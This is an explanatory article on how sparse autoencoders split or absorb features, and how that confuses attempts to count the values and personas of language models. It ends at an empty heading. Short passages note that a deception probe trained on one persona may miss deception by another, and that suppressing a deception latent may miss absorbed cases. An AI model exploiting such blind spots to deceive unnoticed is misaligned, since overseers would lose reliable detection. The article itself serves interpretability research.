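# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders and what counts as one value in a language model

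## Sparse autoencoders, values and the problem of counting

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into a list of simpler parts. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work inside, use it because these parts are often easier to understand than the raw numbers. They must choose the length of the list before training the autoencoder, and a longer list often has several narrow parts where a shorter one has a single general part. This complicates searching language models for values (dispositions to favour some outcomes or conduct over others) and personas (characters with consistent traits that a model can adopt).

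In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to OpenAI's GPT-4o and found separate features for sarcastic advice, sarcasm in reported speech and sarcasm in fiction. A much smaller autoencoder applied to the same model might have only one feature for sarcasm. Counting features would then give three sarcastic personas in the first case and one in the second, although the model had not changed. To judge whether either count describes the model, we need to know what the features are and how the autoencoder learns them.

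### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for the token, called the activation, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning.

Most work with sparse autoencoders assumes that meaning lies in directions in a model's space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard form of this assumption. Each feature, a property that the model represents, has its own direction, and the activation is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding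 the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Because the directions overlap slightly, the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of others, an effect called interference. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

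Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a very small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

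*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places three features in a plane, with directions of length one at 120 degrees to each other. The overlap (inner product) of any two directions is then −1/2. If only the first feature is present, with strength 4, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 4, −2 and −2. Setting negative numbers to zero (ReLU) leaves 4, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. But if all three features are present with equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as if none were present, so superposition works as long as such combinations are rare.

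How well a feature can be recovered also depends on the readout. Two rare features can share a single dimension if they point in opposite directions. Shi and colleagues calculate that a linear readout then recovers at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a readout with a ReLU approaches perfect recovery as they become rarer. A model can therefore contain a feature that scores badly on a linear test.

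Because of superposition, the size of a layer puts no simple limit on the number of features in it. Methods that split an activation into at most *n* components, such as principal component analysis, have too few components to give each feature its own. Sparse autoencoders are designed to get around this limit on the number of components.

### The sparse autoencoder

The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list. In the form that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give, with slightly different letters:

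$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *x* is the activation, a vector of *n* numbers. The vector *z* has *m* numbers, one for each entry in the list, and *m* is usually much larger than *n*. Each entry is a latent, the full list is the dictionary, and *m* is the dictionary size, which many papers call the width. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offset $b_{\text{enc}}$ determine how strongly each latent responds to *x*. The function σ, for instance a ReLU, sets negative responses to zero, so each latent is either inactive (zero) or active (positive).

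The decoder output $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the rebuilt activation when it is active. The autoencoder rebuilds each activation as an offset $b_{\text{dec}}$, which is the same for every input, plus a weighted sum of a few decoder directions. This has the same form as the sum of features that Elhage and colleagues assume for the model itself.

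Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make a loss as small as possible over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, in which *S* measures the activity in *z* and λ sets how heavily that activity counts. A higher λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Some designs add a term that revives latents that have stopped responding to anything.

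Two common measures of activity are L0, the number of active latents, and L1, the sum of their strengths. If two latents are active on a token, with strengths 3 and 4, then L0 is 2 and L1 is 7. People usually mean L0 when they talk about sparsity, but L0 changes in whole steps and provides no useful gradient for training, so early autoencoders penalised L1 instead. This penalty also weakens latents that should be active, and a network can reduce it without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Leask and colleagues describe the usual remedy for this rescaling problem, which is to hold every decoder direction at length one.

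Later designs control L0 more directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the *k* strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. The GPT-4o dictionary of Wang and colleagues is a TopK autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active at a time. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent, sets activations below it to zero, and uses a penalty on L0 itself.

The penalty in this loss applies only to latents that are active on the current token, so it does not limit the total number of latents in the dictionary. Researchers choose that number before training, for reasons such as the available computing power. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the same layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on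 an average token, even though the largest dictionary had more than thirty times as many latents as the smallest.

### Features and latents

The word "feature" has caused much confusion. Templeton and colleagues use it for the entries in their dictionaries. Leask and colleagues call such entries latents, which they define as learned by the autoencoder "rather than a feature of the data". The distinction is essential for counting because a latent is part of the tool and at best a candidate for a feature, which exists in the model whether or not any tool has found it.

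The number of latents in a dictionary can differ widely from the number of features in the model. In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. That leaves roughly 12 million live latents, but even that is not an estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has. Shi and colleagues make the same point about Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. According to its documentation, many latents probably overlap, and 30 million latents would not show that there are 30 million features.

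The dictionary cannot be checked against an independent list of features, and it is hard even to say what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. The first admits arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", and the second excludes properties that a model might use but humans have not thought of. They worked with the third, while admitting that it is slightly circular and that they were not strongly attached to it. None of the three settles the sarcasm example, because "sarcasm" and "sarcasm in fiction" are both functions of the text, both make sense to a human reader, and a large enough network might well have a neuron for each.

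Some researchers hoped that a sparse autoencoder with a big enough dictionary would find the model's true features. Leask and colleagues call such a set of units canonical, and they dispute that autoencoders find one. A canonical set must be unique, with no equally good alternative. It must also be complete and atomic, so that none of its members breaks down into smaller ones. If autoencoders did find such a set, we could count a model's values by looking through the list.

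Other kinds of evidence do not depend on a dictionary. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on activations to read out a property named in advance. Steering means adding a direction to the activations and watching how the model's behaviour changes. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by the evidence they need. In their ranking, a successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the probe has recovered the model's own direction for it. Even recovering that direction would not show that the model uses it. A claim that one value serves many contexts can rest on any of these kinds of evidence, and its strength depends on which kind.

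### Why anyone counts values

The interest in counting comes partly from a debate about what trained agents want. One tradition treats a capable agent as acting to satisfy a single utility function, a consistent ranking of all outcomes by how good they are. Shard theory, which Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Shard Theory*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, starts from a different picture. The podcast AXRP (2023) presented it as an approach to AI alignment that looks for similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

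A shard is an influence on decisions. Past rewards shape it, and particular contexts activate it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The experience is rewarding, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. After enough such episodes, the person has a "friendship shard", which affects their choices only when friends are around. On this view, the values of a person, or of an artificial agent that learns from rewards, are a collection of such influences.

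Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) describes how a collection of shards might develop. Small shards are close to reflexes. Larger ones can plan, and Udell treats them as negotiating with one another inside one agent. When the negotiation goes badly, the agent's behaviour swings with the context, as in a person who avoids bars for weeks and then binges on seeing a drink. If it went perfectly, the agent would behave much as though it maximised one blended utility function. Udell concludes that, if values come as shards, training an AI to have some human values among many alien ones is a partial success for safety, since the human values will influence the outcome of the negotiation. The theory is mainly about agents that learn by reinforcement, and Udell counts its predictions about language models among the less confident ones.

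There is evidence that a language model's values are unified. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) concludes that language models form coherent value systems and that larger models are more coherent. But this finding is about preferences, which cannot settle whether a model contains a single utility function or many shards. In Udell's limiting case, many shards in a perfectly negotiated truce would make the same choices as a single utility function.

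In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model's personas share their representations of what is preferable or whether each persona has its own. They point out that the answer matters for safety tools. A developer may train a probe to detect deception while the model plays one persona, then rely on it when the model plays another. If the two personas use separate representations, the probe may miss deception by the second.

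Unification then means that one value representation serves many contexts, and contextuality means that separate representations serve different contexts. A model can also combine the two, for instance through a common core with additions for particular settings.

A representation shared across contexts is a sign of unified values only if it encodes the evaluation, or at least moves choices in the same way wherever it is active. Udell notes that shards can use the same feature detectors, the circuits that recognise a lollipop or a friend, and still steer towards different ends. Similarly, two personas with opposite values might use the same representation of cruelty, one to avoid cruelty and the other to pursue it.

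### Two questions about dictionaries

Suppose a researcher finds one latent that is active whenever a model favours honesty, in medical advice as well as in fiction, and concludes that the model has a single value of honesty. The shared representation may be a fact about the model, or it may hold only relative to a dictionary of a certain size. Feature splitting occurs when several more specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller dictionary. If the honesty latent splits into one for medical honesty and one for honesty in fiction, the same researcher would have reported two values had they used the larger dictionary.

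Feature splitting already affects practical work. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas of language models, needed a rule for which latents to treat as characteristic of a persona. Requiring a latent to be active in almost every relevant sample can miss a feature that has split into several latents, because the samples are divided among them and each is active in only a fraction. No one had measured splitting in the dictionary the study used, so it assumed 2.5 latents per feature, based on averages of about 1.5 to 3.0 for other dictionaries, and lowered its main threshold to 1/2.5, or 40%. The same formula gives thresholds of 67% and 33% for the two ends of that range, so the list of what belongs to a persona depends partly on a guess about splitting.

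Hierarchies among features complicate claims that a model's values are unified. Many features come in pairs of a general parent and a child that applies only where the parent does, such as sarcasm and fictional sarcasm. A model could represent a value at both levels, and then asking whether it has one value or several would be a badly posed question, since it would have one at the general level and several below it. Absorption makes such a hierarchy hard to see because the parent latent fails to activate on some cases it should cover, where a child latent represents the parent's content instead. A researcher who relied on the parent latent would conclude that the general value does not extend to those contexts, even if it does in the model.

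Both effects make a dictionary look more contextual than the model may be. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) asks whether splitting is evidence that neural networks do not encode hierarchies at all. It attributes the splitting of hierarchies to dictionary learning itself, which would split a general feature even where the network keeps it whole.

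## Why the training objective splits a general feature

An invented model with only one honesty feature shows how training can produce several honesty latents. The directions of its four features are orthogonal unit vectors, with $v$ for honesty and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ for medical, legal and coding contexts. Every input has exactly one context, so the activation is $c_i$ when honesty plays no part in the text and $c_i + v$ when it does. Honesty has the same direction in every context, so the model's representation of it is fully unified.

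To keep the arithmetic short, the calculation sets the decoder's offset to zero and leaves out shrinkage, the slight weakening of active latents that an L1 penalty causes.

### One honesty direction, six latents

The obvious dictionary has four latents, one for each feature, and rebuilds every activation exactly. A medical text without honesty activates one latent, so its L1 is 1, and an honest medical text activates two, so its L1 is 2.

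A fifth latent could have the unit-length decoder direction $(v + c_1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activation of an honest medical text, $c_1 + v$, is $\sqrt{2}$ times this direction, so the new latent can reconstruct it alone, with a strength of about 1.41. The reconstruction is still perfect and the L1 drops from 2 to 1.41, so the loss is lower. This reduction requires the honesty latent to be inactive on honest medical texts. The honesty latent is still active on honest legal and coding texts, so it looks like a general honesty latent with an unexplained gap at medicine, a pattern called absorption.

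With six latents, the same thing can happen in all three contexts. Each context then has one latent for texts without honesty and one for texts with it, and no general honesty latent remains.

| Dictionary | Decoder directions | Mean L1 of an honest input | General honesty latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 latents | $c_1, c_2, c_3, v$ | 2.00 | active in all three contexts |
| 5 latents | the same, plus $(v + c_1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1.80 | silent in medical texts |
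| 6 latents | $c_i$ and $(v + c_i)/\sqrt{2}$ for each context | 1.41 | none |

The means assume that honest texts are equally common in the three contexts. The model is the same in every row.

An ordinary encoder can produce these activations. It can compute the medical-honesty latent as $\text{ReLU}(\sqrt{2}\,(c_1 \cdot x + v \cdot x - 1))$, which is 1.41 on honest medical texts and zero on everything else. It can compute the honesty latent in the five-latent dictionary as $\text{ReLU}(v \cdot x - c_1 \cdot x)$, where the negative weight on the medical direction makes the latent zero on honest medical texts.

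Replacing L1 with L0 strengthens the pressure to split, because splitting then lowers the sparsity penalty on an honest input from 2 to 1. A TopK autoencoder that allows only one active latent per token could not rebuild honest inputs with the four-latent dictionary, but could rebuild them perfectly with the six-latent one. A criterion based on description length would also penalize the extra latents, because it counts the information needed to write the dictionary down.

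Absorption does not even need extra latents if one feature occurs only together with another. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove this for a parent feature such as "starts with S" and a child such as the word "short". They consider a family of autoencoders with two latents and a number δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). As δ grows, the encoder subtracts more of the child's direction from the parent latent's input, and the decoder adds more of the parent's direction to the child latent. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ. When both features are present, the parent latent has strength 1 − δ and the child latent has strength 1. The average L1 of the pair is then

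$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the parent is. The cost falls steadily as δ rises, so gradient descent can slide from no absorption to full absorption without crossing a barrier.

In the proof, the sparsity penalty with both features present falls from 2 to 1 because the child's decoder direction can grow longer than one. If decoder directions had length one, the penalty would be $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which also falls steadily as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, but only to 1.41, as in the honesty example. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested.

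### Values and contexts as colours and shapes

Medical context and honesty are separate features that sometimes combine, as colours and shapes do. Medical context is not a child of honesty, since it can occur without it. An informal note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, uses the example of coloured shapes from Thorpe (1989) to compare ways neurons could represent such combinations. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to dictionaries. A red triangle needs two active latents if the dictionary has "red" and "triangle", but only one if it has "red triangle". Because the training objective favours fewer active latents, it favours the combined latent even if the model treats colour and shape as entirely independent.

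The number of combinations grows quickly. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) describes a set of five colours and three shapes, which needs eight latents if each colour and shape has its own, but fifteen if each combination does. A model with ten values and fifty contexts would need sixty separate latents, but a dictionary of combinations could have 500. Someone who counted each combination as a value would overestimate the number of values by a factor of fifty.

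A real dictionary has a limited number of latents, so each one it uses for a combination of features is unavailable for anything else. Till (2024) gave an early account of this trade-off in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, explaining that a common combination can take the place of a rare feature, which the dictionary then misses altogether.

In the honesty example, if the penalty weight λ is 0.1, a medical-honesty latent lowers the loss by 0.1 × (2 − 1.41), or about 0.059, on every honest medical token. A latent for a missing feature of strength 1 removes a squared error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.1, so it lowers the loss by 0.9 on every token with that feature. Splitting honesty is therefore the better use of a latent only if honest medical tokens are at least about fifteen times as common as tokens with the missing feature. In a small dictionary, common features are still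 missing, so splitting is rarely the better choice. As the dictionary grows, the features left out become rarer, and more splits become worthwhile.

Splitting should therefore also be weaker where combinations are rare. According to the post on composed features, autoencoders should recover separate colours and shapes once there are so many of each that any given pair is rare. By the same reasoning, a feature for honesty should split first in the contexts where honesty is most common.

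Till used the argument to reinterpret an early result from Anthropic. A dictionary with 512 latents had one for "the" in mathematical prose, while a dictionary with 16,384 had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. The Anthropic researchers suggested that the model's true features might be at least this specific, and that smaller dictionaries summarise them. On Till's account, the model has a feature for "the" and features for the various topics, and the larger dictionary has learned their combinations. Once the combinations cover every context where "the" occurs, a general latent for it is redundant.

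### A model with three unrelated values

Both explanations predict the same list of latents, and the honesty example has the same ambiguity. A second model could have three unrelated values, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, in place of the single honesty direction. Each value produces honest answers in only one context, and all the directions are again at right angles. The activations are $c_i$ and $c_i + v_i$. A dictionary with the directions $c_i$ and $(v_i + c_i)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs them perfectly, with a sparsity penalty of 1.41 for each honest input.

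This dictionary also has six latents, which activate on the same texts and with the same strengths as in the first model. Someone who labelled them by reading those texts would write "medical honesty", "legal honesty" and "coding honesty" in both cases. The number of latents and their pattern of activity therefore cannot distinguish one value in three contexts from three values.

The decoder directions can. In the first model, the cosine between the medical and legal honesty latents is

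$$\frac{v + c_1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{v + c_2}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

because both contain $v$. In the second model the same calculation gives 0. Bussmann and colleagues describe the general pattern with punctuation. When a latent for punctuation marks splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, the dictionary no longer has an entry for punctuation, but the direction for it survives inside each of the new decoder directions. This fits the finding of Leask and colleagues that latents in larger dictionaries often decompose into combinations of latents from smaller ones.

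In a real model, the raw cosine could be misleading because contexts may resemble one another. Suppose the medical, legal and coding directions had cosines of 0.8 with one another. The three latents for unrelated values would then have cosines of 0.4, close to the 0.5 that a shared value produces in the original example. A better method is to remove each honesty latent's component along its own context direction, which the six-latent dictionary also contains, and then compare the remainders. In the first model, the remainders all point along $v$, so their cosines are 1. In the second model, they are $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, with cosines of 0.

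Comparing dictionary sizes would also help. Four latents can rebuild the first model's activations exactly but not the second's, because those span six dimensions. So if a general latent in a small dictionary rebuilds honest inputs well in every context, that is some evidence for a shared direction, even if a larger dictionary splits the latent.

### Why a parent and child cannot coexist

These examples compare a few dictionaries chosen by hand. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any dictionary must meet at an optimum of the L1 loss, where no small change lowers the loss. These conditions require no assumptions about how the model produced its activations.

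The main condition relates the angles between latents to the times at which they are active. For each latent, divide its strength on a token by its average strength over the data, and write $u^{[i]}$ for the list of these relative strengths on token $i$. For a latent $d$, let $\cos\theta_d$ be the list of cosines between its decoder direction and those of the other latents. At an optimum,

$$1 - \cos\theta_d \;\in\; \text{conv}\{\,u^{[i]} : z_d^{[i]} = 0\,\}$$

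where $u^{[i]}$ covers the latents other than $d$. The set on the right is a convex hull: it contains every weighted average of the relative strengths seen on tokens where $d$ is inactive. In words, while one latent is off, the others must still vary enough, and the amount they need depends on the angles between them.

With only two latents, the convex hull is an interval from the smallest to the largest relative strength of the second latent while the first is off. If the first latent is "dog" and the second is "labrador", then "labrador" is off whenever "dog" is off, because every labrador is a dog. Its relative strength is then always zero, so the interval is the single point 0. The condition therefore requires the cosine to be exactly 1, which would make the two directions identical. For any other angle, some small change lowers the loss. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain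 both a latent for honesty that is active wherever honesty occurs and a separate latent for honesty in medicine.

Feature splitting removes the conflict by turning the hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories, such as labrador, poodle and terrier. These are stable if their directions are at right angles and some tokens contain none of them. Dorrell treats absorption as the same process with one extra category, "none of the others". For example, a general honesty latent that does not activate on medical texts has become a latent for honesty outside medicine, and it no longer overlaps with the medical honesty latent.

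If a child feature occurs only with its parent feature and has no latent of its own, an optimal dictionary that contains the parent must mix some of the child's direction into the parent's latent, whether or not the model stores the two at right angles. So even in a small dictionary, a general latent may combine the general feature with whatever usually accompanies it.

The condition applies only to strict hierarchies, and a few exceptions can satisfy it. Suppose a child latent is active on 1% of tokens, always with strength 1. Its average strength is 0.01, so its relative strength is 100 whenever it is active. A single token with the child active and the parent inactive would widen the interval to span 0 to 100. Since $1 - \cos\theta$ lies between 0 and 2, the pair would then satisfy the condition at any angle.

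The four-latent honesty dictionary also passes the pairwise test, because honesty and each context sometimes occur without the other. Training can settle on this dictionary when the autoencoder has exactly four latents, but the dictionary is no longer stable when a fifth can be added.

### How far splitting can go

Dorrell also derives a test for whether adding a latent would lower the loss. The paper's penalty is 2λ times the L1 norm, so λ is half the weight in the earlier loss. If a new latent points along the remaining error on some token and has a small strength $a$, it reduces the squared error by about $2a$ times the length of that error and adds $2\lambda a$ to the penalty, so it lowers the loss if the error is longer than λ.

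At an optimum, shrinkage leaves an error of exactly λ along the direction of each active latent. On an honest medical text, the four-latent dictionary has two active latents at right angles, so the error has a length of at least $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, or 1.41λ. Because this exceeds λ, adding a new latent lowers the loss. The same is true for any token that activates two latents with different directions. With unlimited latents, splitting therefore continues until no token activates more than one.

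The number of latents at that point depends on the shape of the data. Each activation is a point in space that lies on a ray, a straight line running outward from the decoder's offset. All points on one ray can share a latent because they differ only in strength. Points within a distance λ of the offset need no latent. The smallest dictionary that reaches the lowest possible loss has one latent for each ray needed to cover the remaining points.

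The honesty example has six rays, three for the contexts alone and three for the contexts with honesty, so six latents are enough and a seventh would not help. The example assumes a zero offset, which is the best choice when λ is small and more than half of all tokens contain none of these features.

A value whose activations vary only in strength would therefore keep one latent in a dictionary of any size, unless it was active more than half the time. If honesty appeared alone, sometimes weakly and sometimes strongly, every activation would lie on the ray along $v$. In Dorrell's solution for data that vary along a single line, no feature needs more than two latents. A feature active less than half the time needs one, and a feature active more often needs two that point in opposite directions.

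Values in a language model are unlikely to appear in such isolation. If the medical context $c_1$ has a fixed strength and honesty $v$ varies, $c_1 + 0.5v$ and $c_1 + v$ lie on different rays, and a large enough dictionary would have a latent for each. Till had argued informally that changing proportions would produce more and more combination latents. Real activations mix many features, so almost every token may have its own ray. In the limit, the number of latents approaches the number of distinct tokens in the data and does not indicate how many values the model has. Before that limit, if an honesty latent splits, something else in the activations varies along with honesty, which could be a second value or just the topic.

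### Do trained autoencoders behave this way?

Dorrell tested the main condition on an autoencoder with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the threshold to 0.2% raised the totals to 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, again without a violation. One exceptional token can be enough for a pair to pass, so this evidence is weaker than it may seem from the number of pairs. Still, no common latent was strictly nested inside another, although ordinary language has many nested categories.

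The same autoencoder failed the test on activations it had not been trained for, with 22 violating pairs on layer 6 of the model and 146 on layer 4. All of these pairs were strict hierarchies. Violations also appeared when GPT-2 processed German and French Wikipedia or computer code, but not English Wikipedia.

The unfamiliar texts had created these hierarchies. In the training data, one latent responded to foreign words inside English text, and others responded to English grammatical words such as "that" and "which". They almost never overlapped. Of the 2,129 times one grammar latent was active, the foreign-word latent was also active only 14 times. On French or German text, the foreign-word latent was active almost everywhere, so the grammar latents seemed to be its children.

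The same could happen in research on personas. If researchers apply a dictionary trained on web text to unusual role-play, one latent may be active throughout, and other latents will then appear nested within it. This would look like a general value with specific versions below it, but the cause would be a mismatch between the dictionary and the text. Dorrell suggests using the conditions to detect such mismatches.

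The theory's main condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy it without being optimal. Dorrell tested the condition only on pairs and some larger groups of latents. The theory also assumes the L1 penalty and the best possible strengths for every token, whereas a real autoencoder must compute the strengths with its encoder. In the honesty example, a standard encoder can reach the split solution exactly, but this may not hold in larger cases.

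Training may not reach an optimum. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. In theory, a parent feature and a child feature that occurs only with it should merge into a combined latent, but none of the autoencoders contained one, and none recovered all the features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with about 10 to 28 times as much activity as the true features had, and most of their latents matched no single feature well. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference.

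These were basic L1 autoencoders without the usual techniques for reviving inactive latents, and about eight features were active at once in a small space, so the result may not carry over to the dictionaries used on language models. It does mean that researchers cannot infer from the loss function alone what a trained autoencoder contains.

### When one shared direction is cheaper

The same kind of objective can also merge specific features into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this happens for a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as its members. Each member has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is common to the family, $r_i$ is specific to the member and α sets the size of the specific part. All these component directions are at right angles. If $k$ members are present on a token, the activation is

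$$x = k\,v + \alpha \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{active}} r_i$$

Zhang and colleagues use an L0 penalty, so each active latent costs λ regardless of its strength. A dictionary with one latent per member rebuilds the activation perfectly at a cost of $\lambda k$. A dictionary with a single latent for $v$ pays λ once but loses all the specific parts, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is at least as cheap when

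$$\lambda \;\ge\; \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With α = 0.5, this boundary is 0.5 for two active members and 0.375 for three, and it approaches 0.25 as the number of members grows.

In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues call this collapse into a shared family direction "absorption", meaning that the general latent replaces the specific ones. Chanin and colleagues use the word for nearly the reverse, in which specific latents take cases away from a general latent. *HiPACE* acknowledges the difference and does not apply its formula to the gaps that Chanin and colleagues study.

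When only one member is present ($k = 1$), the loss is $\lambda$ with separate latents and $\lambda + \alpha^2$ with a shared latent, so merging increases the loss however high the penalty is. This fits the honesty example, because honesty in medicine and honesty in coding seldom occur on the same token. Different values may well occur together, for example when one answer involves weighing honesty, fairness and kindness. If they share a direction for good conduct, a high penalty could lead the autoencoder to merge them into a single latent. It could then have too many latents for one value and too few for a group of related values.

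The evidence for the boundary is strongest in simulated data. The predicted boundary was within 6% of the observed crossover in all 30 settings, but this test only compared the losses of the two dictionaries, without any training. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders, 12 of 16 settings came within one step of the predicted number of active latents.

To test the theory on a real model, they used public TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160m, a small open language model, and word families from the lexical database WordNet. They compared how well decoder directions matched a family's shared direction with how well they matched the directions of its members. The theory predicts a smaller difference in families with a higher boundary. The correlations between boundary and difference were −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11, and on new families they were −0.61 and −0.91.

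Zhang and colleagues chose this measure after their preregistered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, opposite to the prediction. They traced that result to differences in family size. They fixed the new measure before scoring the new families, so the later result is a fair test of the ordering. It does not test the value of the boundary, because a TopK autoencoder has no penalty weight to compare with $\lambda_c$. In a steering experiment at layer 6, adding the family's shared direction raised the model's score for the family name by the same amount as adding a member's direction, so the experiment could not show which direction the model was using.

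## Experiments in which the true features are known

To test whether a dictionary has split a feature that the model keeps whole, researchers need a feature whose correct value they know, such as whether a word starts with S. They can check a latent for "starts with S" against the spelling of every English word. They have no such check for "values honesty", because two readers may disagree about whether a tactful reply is honest, and the model's boundary may differ from both of theirs. Artificial data offer even more certainty than spelling, because researchers choose the features themselves and can compare each latent with them.

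### The S latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues tested dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They gave the model a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then asked it for the first letter of another word. They recorded the activation at that word and trained a probe for each letter on 80% of the words, keeping the other 20% for testing. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

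Most letters had one or two latents that clearly lined up with the reference probe, but these latents classified words less well than the probes in every dictionary. In dictionaries with few active latents per token, the letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words. In dictionaries with many active latents per token, they caught most words but were often wrong when active.

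One latent at layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for variants of the word "short" activated instead. The cosine between this latent's decoder direction and the S probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the S latent's. But its activation was about five times as strong as the S latent's on other words, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the rebuilt activation.

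To find out whether the model used this component, Chanin and colleagues ablated individual latents (set them to zero) and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the wrong letters. Ablating the "short" latent lowered this margin by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. When they took the S direction out of the "short" latent and ablated only the rest, there was no significant effect, so the model had been getting the letter from the latent's S component.

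People often label a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active. This method cannot reveal a gap like the one at "short", because those texts never include the cases where the latent fails to activate.

### How often absorption occurs

A feature can split into latents that together still cover it. In one dictionary, for example, "starts with L" had one latent for capital letters and one for lower-case letters. To allow for such cases, Chanin and colleagues added latents one at a time to a small classifier. If a new latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it among the letter's main latents.

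They then measured absorption in three steps:

1. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the letter's main latents are silent.
2. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent that is active on those words.
3. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

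The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. It rose with dictionary size and as the number of active latents fell. According to Shi and colleagues, the mean rates reached about 0.35. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in dictionaries they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The affected letters varied widely between dictionaries, so a gap in one dictionary may be absent from another for the same model.

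Tuning the autoencoder's size or sparsity reduced absorption but did not remove it. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption can occur without spare latents, and confirmed this in artificial data. They trained an autoencoder with four latents on four features at right angles to one another. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature perfectly. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the first latent did not activate wherever the second feature was present. The latents for the two unrelated features were still correct.

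Absorption may also affect attempts to control a model through its latents. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that Gemma named by turning off the latent for the true letter and turning on the latent for another. This worked better on average with the smaller dictionaries, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. A developer who suppressed a latent for deception might likewise miss the contexts in which other latents had absorbed it.

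### Criticisms and a later benchmark

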